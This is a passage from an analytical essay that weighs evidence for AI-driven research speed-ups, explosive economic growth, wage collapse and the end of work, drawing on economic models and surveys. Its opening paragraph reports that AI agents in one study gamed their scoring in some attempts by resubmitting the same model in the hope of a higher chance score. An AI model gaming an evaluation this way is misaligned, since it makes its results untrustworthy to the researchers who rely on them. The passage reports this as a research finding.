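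The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded these attempts, but note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These results support the claim that AI can speed up research when a program can score the answer. They provide little evidence on whether that speed-up produces AI that is better at research, because a small model that flatters people less is no better at research. In a follow-up that came closer to testing this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker AI had helped to train a stronger one, but it improved the stronger model's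 behaviour rather than its ability to build a successor.

Choosing what to research is a separate skill, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, all written by an AI. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Only pairs with confident judgements and a clear gap between the two scores were kept. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

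With so few pairs, each model's score could be wrong by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's score may be due to chance. The human figure is also an estimate, based on comparing the scores that different researchers gave each proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the AI had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The test still shows that a model can be among the best at carrying out computer tasks without any clear skill at picking good research.

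Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar weakness in the whole projects whose papers expert reviewers rejected. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to design faults, and were slow to abandon dead ends.

Good judgement matters to the compute objection because researchers can get by with fewer chips if they choose better experiments. If AI stays poor at choosing them, millions of AI researchers would mostly generate more experiments than their companies could run. But the evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

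### From faster research to superintelligence

Even if the speed-up does feed itself, it may not last long enough, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the most that any given chip can do. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts that limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, or about 20 to 53 doublings. The estimate is mostly informed guesswork, since nobody has a good way to measure the distance, but it leaves room for a large explosion.

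The gains must also make AI smarter, but most models of the intelligence explosion only increase the number of copies. Ho and Whitfill write that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI work, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish ten times as fast, and more copies of the same AI would not speed it up further.

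Long training runs could be another limit, since the largest now take three months or more. If progress were ten times as fast, a model trained for three months would be as outdated when it finished as a two-and-a-half-year-old model is today. Companies can improve a model after its main training and use more efficient methods to reach the same level of ability in a shorter run, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

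Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that only narrow abilities would accelerate. AI might become extremely good at making AI training more efficient, because a computer can score the result within hours, while improving much more slowly at medicine or running a company. That could count as an intelligence explosion by the measures researchers use and still fall short of superintelligence.

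Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. AI has improved quickly for years while people did most of the research and companies bought more chips, and the same process could carry it past human level, though more slowly than an explosion would. The compute objection, even if it is right, is therefore a reason to expect superintelligence later, but it doesn't rule it out.

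## Test the step to abundance

Superintelligence would run in data centres, but abundance consists mostly of things produced elsewhere, such as food, houses, energy and medicine. Forecasters describe three ways AI could increase the supply of these things. It could find new ideas faster, as in Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up of biology. Companies could copy AI workers instead of hiring people, so the number of workers would no longer depend on the number of people. AI could also run robots that build factories and more robots.

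The second and third matter more than the first. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who have reviewed the growth models, conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating only the research would speed up that change but might not cause it. An intelligence explosion might therefore not be enough to bring abundance.

### How output could feed on itself

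*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) bases the case for explosive growth on the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth gradually accelerated. Then, as families grew richer, they began to have fewer children. Extra output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies has been steady for the past 150 years. If AI and robots could do people's work, extra output would again lead to more workers, and growth could accelerate again.

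Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write this loop as an equation for output:

Y = A · K^d

K is the stock of everything that output can buy, which now includes AI workers, and A is the level of technology. d is 1 if doubling K doubles output, and lower if some necessary input, such as land, cannot double. Companies improve technology by spending part of output on research, with returns r. This is the same ratio as in the previous section, but for the whole economy instead of AI software. Growth accelerates if r + d is above 1.

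Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, based on a study of how much harder it has become to raise American productivity. That is far too low for research alone to set off an explosion, but with r at that level, an explosion only requires d to exceed 0.68. A second factory with its own robots should produce about as much as the first, which would put d close to 1.

Growth could be explosive even with no new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu find that output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. At 2023 hardware prices, and with a middling estimate of how much computing a human brain does, an AI worker would cost about $15,000. To reach 30% growth, people would have to save 20% of output, an ordinary rate for a rich country. But if the brain does ten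 times as much computing, they would have to save all of it. The $15,000 also leaves out the cost of a robot body.

The American government's input-output tables allow a more concrete estimate. They record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and so how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses the tables to calculate that a fully automated economy, with the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions, would double its physical output about once a year. Today a company gains little from a factory it cannot staff, which is one reason people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes. With robots to staff factories, companies would reinvest far more. A $30,000 robot that worked round the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

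*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account of the same calculation, adds the likely costs and delays one at a time. The figures below assume that factories run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 134% |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years | 120% |
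| Also doubled costs for mining and fuel | 1.0 years | 101% |
| Also time for construction and delivery | 1.2 years | 80% |
| Also consumption by people | 2.2 years | 38% |

The last row is a little above the threshold for explosive growth. If factories kept their present hours, that row would show about 26%, just below the threshold.

These rates also apply to an economy that has already shifted towards mines, machine tools and construction sites. Binder expects that shift to take several years. Electricity supply, for example, would take about four years to double for the first time. Meanwhile, investors would outbid households for machines and materials, so physical goods would become more expensive at first.

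Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives another reason to expect a delay. Once a company has trained a powerful AI, it can run millions of copies, but it would need years to build millions of robots. Until then, AI could direct human workers. According to the paper, workers might become twice as productive and their organisations three times as productive, while twice as many people did manual work. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level, though all three factors are guesses.

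### The Baumol effect

All of this assumes that machines can do every job in production. Many economists doubt this and argue that a few jobs machines can't do would limit how much the rest could produce.

Their reasoning starts from an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times as much. Orchestras must still pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As goods from fast-improving industries get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and slow-improving industries come to make up most of the economy. Growth then depends mostly on how quickly those slower industries improve.

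Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in 2017. They showed that growth could stay limited even if machines did nearly every task, but could explode if machines did every task, including research. Charles Jones now calls the tasks machines haven't taken over "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

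### When half of everything is free

Suppose half of all spending goes on goods that AI makes free, and the other half on goods it doesn't affect. How much the unaffected goods matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which the previous section used for chips and researchers. Here it measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. If σ is 0.5 and a good's relative price halves, people buy only about 1.4 times as much of it, so they spend less on it.

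With σ at 0.5, real income Y follows a simple rule:

1/Y = s/a + (1 − s)/b

The letter s is the share of spending that first went on the goods that become free, a is the quantity of those goods, and b is the quantity of the others. All of a, b and Y start at 1. The calculation then has two steps:

1. The free goods become unlimited. The term s/a shrinks to zero, which leaves Y = b/(1 − s). With s at one half, income doubles.
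2. The people and machines that used to make the free goods move to the other industries. Those industries now have all the economy's resources instead of the fraction 1 − s, so b rises to 1/(1 − s).

Together they give Y = 1/(1 − s)². If half of spending becomes free, real income rises fourfold and no further, however many free goods the machines produce. If 90% becomes free, it rises a hundredfold.

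Economists disagree about both σ and the second step. For other values of σ, the exponent 2 becomes 1/(1 − σ) if resources move and σ/(1 − σ) if they don't.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3, resources stay | σ = 0.3, resources move | σ = 0.5, resources stay | σ = 0.5, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times the income | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
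| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find small gains in output because they use a σ of 0.3 and, in their simplest exercise, assume that resources don't move. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by at most 2% for any σ up to 0.5. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they count as a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. Erdil and Besiroglu let resources move and cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another.

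Binder's answer to weak links is a case of the same formula. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could help with the remaining one. This is the formula's result for σ = 0, the most pessimistic elasticity, where no task can replace another. It holds only if workers can move to the remaining task.

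Moving is the assumption I would question first in real life, since a translator cannot start work as an electrician on Monday.

The formula also assumes that σ stays constant even as the price falls to zero, far outside any data economists have, and that the free goods need no energy or materials. It is too pessimistic in assuming that the remaining industries' methods don't change, since an AI that can diagnose a wiring fault would help the electrician too.

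A limit on how far income can rise does not determine how fast it rises. A fourfold rise over twenty years requires growth of about 7% a year, while a hundredfold rise over ten years requires about 58%. Income could therefore grow explosively for a decade or more and still reach a ceiling.

### How soon the last tasks go

Jones and Tonetti also built a full simulation, in which workers do move and machines gradually take over both production and research. They first looked at how automation had raised productivity in American business since 1950. Machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If companies had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which improved faster,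 so future growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. But if 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. The title of Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) sums up Jones's view.

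The sceptics' own model thus produces explosive growth if every task can be automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of the simulation. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by another group of economists, accepts that weak links slow growth but argues that automating new tasks fast enough can make up for it. It adds that an economy only just past the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades to show it.

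The historical half of the simulation is less reliable than its precise results suggest. Nobody keeps records of when machines took over which tasks, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halved the estimated rate of automation, the minimum advantage of machines over people in American business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Past rates may also be a poor guide to human-level AI, which by definition could quickly take over nearly all cognitive tasks.

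Binder has no data on the last tasks left to automate. He expects that somebody will have worked out how to automate them by the time the economy has grown twentyfold. That is plausible for factory work, but less so for jobs that the law or customers reserve for people.

### Energy, land, rules and habits

Physical limits leave a lot of room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If each unit of output kept needing as much built-up land as it does now, output could grow about 67-fold before built-up land covered all habitable land. At 30% growth a year, that would take sixteen years. The practical limit would come sooner, since people also want farms and forests, but taller buildings and better methods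 would delay it.

Most minerals are not a major obstacle either, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the economy much. Oil is the exception. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar panels and batteries would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half, before allowing for construction delays and consumption.

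Governments could do more to hold growth back, but Erdil and Besiroglu think they would be unlikely to succeed. They cite England, which restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers took out machines, workers and blueprints anyway. Binder adds that if one country banned the robots, another would build them and grow rich.

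Competition of that kind works better for goods that can be shipped than for houses, hospitals and schools, which have to be built near their users and under local rules. A country could import cars for almost nothing and still refuse permission for the flats its people need. So even if regulation fails to prevent explosive growth in world output, it may still keep some of the largest items in a household budget expensive.

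Adoption takes time even where the law allows it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists point out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Some also note that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. China came close, but largely by catching up with richer countries.

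Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* allows for this delay and still predicts that GDP will go "vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. It gives even odds that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of it. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread, but AI could help to install itself and train staff. Binder dismisses a delay of a few years as small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair when judging whether abundance will come, but not when judging a promise that it will come by a certain date.

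### Years to a tenfold income

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold rise is therefore a reasonable minimum for abundance, and how long it takes depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years to a tenfold income |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists' median forecast for the United States | 93 |
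| 3.5% | The same economists, if AI progresses very rapidly | 67 |
| 7.4% | Metaculus forecast for the world, five years after AGI | 32 |
| 30% | Threshold for explosive growth | 8.8 |
| 100% | Binder's fully automated economy | 3.3 |

The number of years a tenfold rise takes is ln 10 / ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. The table assumes a constant growth rate and population. Binder's figure measures physical output, mostly machines and materials, so it can't be read directly as household income. If the automated economy reinvested only half of what it made, it would double every 20 months, and a tenfold rise would take about five and a half years.

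Someone aged 30 today could live to see abundance if growth is 7.4% a year, but probably not if it is 3.5%. Growth at the rate forecast on Metaculus would bring a tenfold rise within a working lifetime if it lasted.

### What the national accounts show

So far AI has affected the economy mainly through the money companies spend on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, uses the Federal Reserve's forecasting model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three-quarters of that went on imports, which count towards other countries' output, leaving roughly 0.3%. The stock market boom, which has encouraged people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

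An earlier calculation by Furman gave a very different impression. It suggested that the American economy would hardly have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). But it simply subtracted that investment from the total. The newer estimate is a better guide to what AI has added because it also allows for imports and for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing.

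Neither figure measures abundance, since a data centre adds to GDP while builders work on it, whether or not anyone finds it useful later. Productivity is a better measure, and Furman calls the signs of an AI effect there "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* finds that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It also finds that the boom has raised memory chip prices and added to overall inflation, much as Binder predicts for the early stages of a larger boom.

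Even the recent productivity growth may be partly illusory. Output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that rose by only 0.07%, which counts equipment as well as labour and adjusts for how intensively both are used. Statisticians may be missing some benefits because many people use AI for free, but that gap has been small in the past. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

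Forecasts based on this evidence are modest. Jones and Tonetti report Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over a decade, and Aghion and Simon Bunel's reply, with an estimate of 0.7 points. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities. If so, Acemoglu's estimate has little bearing on superintelligence. In an interview reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman predicted a larger increase, with annual productivity growth rising from 1.5% to about 2.5%, but not to the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

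The economist William Nordhaus proposed using such accounts to look for an approaching singularity. If machines were about to take over production, capital's share of income should be rising and productivity growth speeding up. Nordhaus ran these tests before the present AI boom and concluded that no singularity was near. The signs are still mixed. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in American business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. That rise fits the prediction, but nearly all of it came before ChatGPT. The productivity figures show no clear acceleration due to AI.

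Tests like these may give little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually explodes and one that eventually stagnates look the same for the next 75 years, because the difference appears only when machines reach the last few tasks. The accounts are good evidence that AI has not brought abundance yet, but weak evidence about what human-level AI would do.

### Goods that stay scarce

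Some goods remain scarce however much the economy produces. Robots could build a thousand flats, but only a few could overlook the same park. Other goods, such as a place at the most admired university or the original of a famous painting, are valuable because most people don't have them. Economists call these positional goods. If everyone's income rises tenfold, nobody is better able to outbid others for them.

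The squared formula does not apply here, because workers who leave other industries cannot make more park views. Only its first step applies, which lowers the ceiling to 1/(1 − s). Suppose that goods in fixed supply take 10% of spending, everything else becomes ten times as plentiful, and σ is still 0.5. Real income then rises to about 5.3 times its original level instead of ten times, and the fixed goods take 53% of spending. If everything else becomes a hundred times as plentiful, real income rises to 9.2 times its original level, and people spend 92% of their money bidding against one another for the fixed goods.

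Technology could soften this. Fast, cheap transport would put more homes within reach of the park, and convincing virtual reality might satisfy some people who would otherwise want the view. Both would raise σ. Neither would help with status, because no substitute can put more people in first place.

People may also want some things only from other people. Computers have long played better chess than any human, but human champions still earn money from tournaments because spectators want to watch people play. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5 to 10% of today's tasks might be similar. Unlike park views, these services can expand as people leave other jobs, so the ceiling on output is much higher. At that share, with a σ of 0.7, output could still grow more than a thousandfold. Even if a quarter of tasks needed a human and σ were only a third, it could grow eightfold.

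All of this is compatible with abundance, in the sense of most goods costing very little. But it conflicts with Musk's promise that nobody will need money, because people would still need some way to decide who gets the flat by the park.

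## Test the end of work

Abundance is little use to someone with no money, and most people get their money from a job. In the popular story, machines take the jobs and people are better off without them. Four things have to be true for that to happen, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next:

1. Machines can do every task that people do for pay. Tests of AI models and robots can show this.
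2. Firms use machines for all of those tasks. This depends on costs, laws and customers, which no test of AI measures.
3. People lose paid work. Employment and wage figures can show this, but they must cover the whole economy, because people who lose one job may find another.
4. People live well without paid work. This depends on who receives the income from the machines, and on how people fare when nobody needs them to do anything.

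### When machines can do every job

The broadest test so far covers office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will complete most text-based tasks 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. But success only means that the work was of minimally sufficient quality, and the sample excludes manual tasks.

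The best-known forecast for all work comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Two earlier rounds had used almost the same questions. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

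| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. They may also have thought more about physical work, or have answered about adoption despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario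 Analysis* (2026) also confuses the question with adoption when it describes the 2116 date as one that requires "economic deployment".

Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Researchers who were asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. The answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined all the versions and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual researchers still disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance for 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The dates 2047 and 2116 differ mostly because researchers were asked different questions, so quoting only one leaves out how much the answer depended on the question.

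The survey is now out of date. The same researchers thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. The survey's organisers ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The closest thing to an update is a spring 2026 forecast from a different panel, on a narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it did, expected it by 2050. The institute's definition covers only non-physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, a price at which few firms would replace an employee.

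### When firms would use them

Machines often remain too expensive to replace workers long after they can do the work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in ten years, so some of these tasks must start out extremely expensive to automate. The estimate may not apply to language models, which a company can train once and sell to many customers.

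New technology can be slow to replace workers even when their job has lost its purpose. Patrick Molgaard, a forecaster quoted by Metaculus, points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although their work was already effectively obsolete.

Firms might also automate faster than is good for them. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings on wages, but when those people spend less, other firms lose sales too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this and finds that lower wages weaken the incentive to automate by making people cheaper to keep, but firms still automate too much because each ignores the sales its layoffs cost other firms.

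### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists often answer fears about jobs with comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its supply is limited, so it should do the work where its lead is largest and people should do the rest. The argument is sound as long as computing power is scarce, but it only shows that people will have useful work, which could still pay very little.

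Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what the pay would be. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, people doing work that machines also do earn:

W = A × C

C is the computing power needed to replace an hour of a person's work, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power produces.

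Suppose it takes 1 unit of computing power to replace an hour spent drafting contracts and 10 units, counting the robot and its energy, to replace an hour spent repairing boilers. Each unit produces $2 of goods wherever it is used. Someone who can do both jobs should repair boilers, because each hour of repair frees 10 units, worth $20. Nobody would pay them more than $20 an hour, since a machine could do the work for that. The table shows an economy with 100 such workers as computing power grows.

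| Units of computing power | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $200,000 | $20 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold, but the wage stays the same. Comparative advantage doesn't raise it, because there are enough machines to repair boilers too, and that sets the price of a repair. Similarly, a small country has to accept the prices of a much larger trading partner.

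Whether workers would be worse off depends on what they earned before. Restrepo argues that average wages could not fall below those in a world without AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. This argument fails if the zone also needs land or minerals, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. In a reply to Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues raise a more serious objection. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already use a lot of machines and earn more because of them.

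In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how automation affects wages. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the least demanding tasks first. In their model, wages rise at first because people are still essential for the other tasks and have more to work with. Wages later fall because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks that are left. How soon this happens depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with investment, since new machines and buildings make workers scarcer relative to capital.

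Once machines can do every task, the wage in this model falls back to what people would earn without machines. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is about 64% below the initial wage. Wages could therefore fall far below today's even if, as Restrepo says, they would be no lower than in a world without automation.

| How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
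| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks at once, then the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

These simulations leave out two forces that have opposite effects on wages. If AI also does research, better technology raises everyone's productivity, and wages can climb again after a collapse. But if the economy needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when automation is slow. With a tenth of income going to such resources, wages peak after about ten years in the gentlest scenario. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely but did not build a model that includes both, so the theory can't be used to predict where wages would end up.

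Workers' wages can rise even as their share of income falls. If the share drops from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises by 30%, wages go up by about 8%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that a falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. It also finds that more automation should still raise wages in all twelve rich countries it studied. But in its model, wages start to fall once the share drops below a certain level, and a share close to zero would presumably be well below that level.

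Wages can fall without jobs disappearing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates a loss of labour income into fewer jobs and less income from each job, and notes that the split depends on how tasks are grouped into jobs. In Restrepo's model, anyone can find work at the wage set by competition with machines. If that wage were $2 an hour, people with another income would probably stop working, while people without one would have to accept it.

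### Work that people want from people

Restrepo's cap on wages applies only if enough computing power can substitute for a human. He thinks it usually can, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sport, where, as Thompson and colleagues point out, the audience pays to see people struggle and win.

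In *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) separates lasting human work from jobs that people will keep only for a while because of laws, mistrust or slow adoption. The lasting work includes human connection, sport and the arts, religion, and the oversight of AI. With Suh, he calculated that wages could keep growing if society reserved some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. But a government that held back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible would eventually give up almost all of the output the economy could have produced.

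Human services could employ everyone while remaining a small part of the economy. If output grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of their income on human services, that spending would equal today's entire output, which is more than all of today's wages. The calculation fails if a few owners receive most of the income, because someone with a million times the average income will not buy a million times as many services.

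### What has happened to jobs so far

If AI is replacing people, employment should fall first among young workers, because a firm can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. American research has found that after generative AI spread, employment fell among people starting out in the most exposed occupations, with little effect on older colleagues. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Losses caused by AI should be concentrated in the firms that use it, so at least part of the decline probably has another cause.

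Davis (2026) found that employment in the American sectors most exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. A sharp drop in demand for workers would normally reduce both. However, average pay can hold up despite such a drop if the missing workers are mostly juniors on low salaries.

Companies surveyed in November 2025 for S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) reported cuts in office support, translation, manufacturing and customer service, partly offset by new jobs managing AI. The survey's measure of the net effect is the share of firms reporting more employees because of AI minus the share reporting fewer, so a firm that cut ten jobs counts the same as one that cut ten thousand.

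### Forecasts to 2035

The forecasters on Metaculus' Labor Automation Forecasting Hub expect large changes by 2035, but nothing close to an end of work in the United States:

- Total employment falls by about 3%, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3%.
- Employment falls by 17.2% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grows by 4.6% in the least exposed.
- The working week shrinks from 38 hours to 34.
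- Unemployment among young graduates of four-year colleges doubles, from 6% to 12%.
- Wages rise, and family resources hold steady or grow at every income level, with the richest families gaining most.

Together, the forecasts for employment and hours imply that Americans will do about 13% less paid work. If the week kept shrinking at the forecast rate, it would take until about 2080 to reach the 15 hours that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted. Forecasters also expect more "dark leisure", in which people are at their jobs but not doing much, so actual work may fall faster than the statistics show. Some think the headline figure understates the decline. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the site's professional forecasters, expects employment to fall by about 11% once people who have given up looking for work are counted.

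### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, whether people can live well without work depends on who those owners are. People could receive a universal high income as a tax-funded payment or as a return on something they own.

American GDP is roughly $90,000 per person. Paying everyone $60,000 a year would take two-thirds of it, while all American taxes now raise a little over a quarter of GDP. If the economy were ten times as large, the same payment would take less than 7%. The promise is impossible to fund today, so it depends on the growth that the previous section examined. The most dangerous period would come in between, because in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios wages collapse within a few years, well before output has grown tenfold. Governments would also have to find new things to tax, because they now get much of their revenue from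 wages.

The calculation changes if the public owns some of the machines. Suppose machines earn all the income in an economy ten times today's size, and a public fund owns a fifth of them. If the fund paid out everything it earned, each person would receive twice today's output per person, without any tax. It would pay less if it reinvested some of its earnings, as private owners would, and somebody would first have to buy or take the machines. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and Korinek lists "universal basic capital" beside basic income.

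AI companies accept that the problem exists but have not solved it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests new taxes if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, with the proceeds shared through basic income, national investment funds or shares in companies. The company admits it is less certain about the right answers here, and it gives no cost figures.

The political difficulty may be greater than the financial one. Workers can bargain now because employers need their labor and governments need their taxes. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* warns that both kinds of leverage would weaken. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, in which case workers might not even receive the wage that Restrepo's model predicts. Citizens would then be asking for a share of the income when they had little left to withhold. A public stake would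 be easier to win while employers still need workers, though a later government could take it away.

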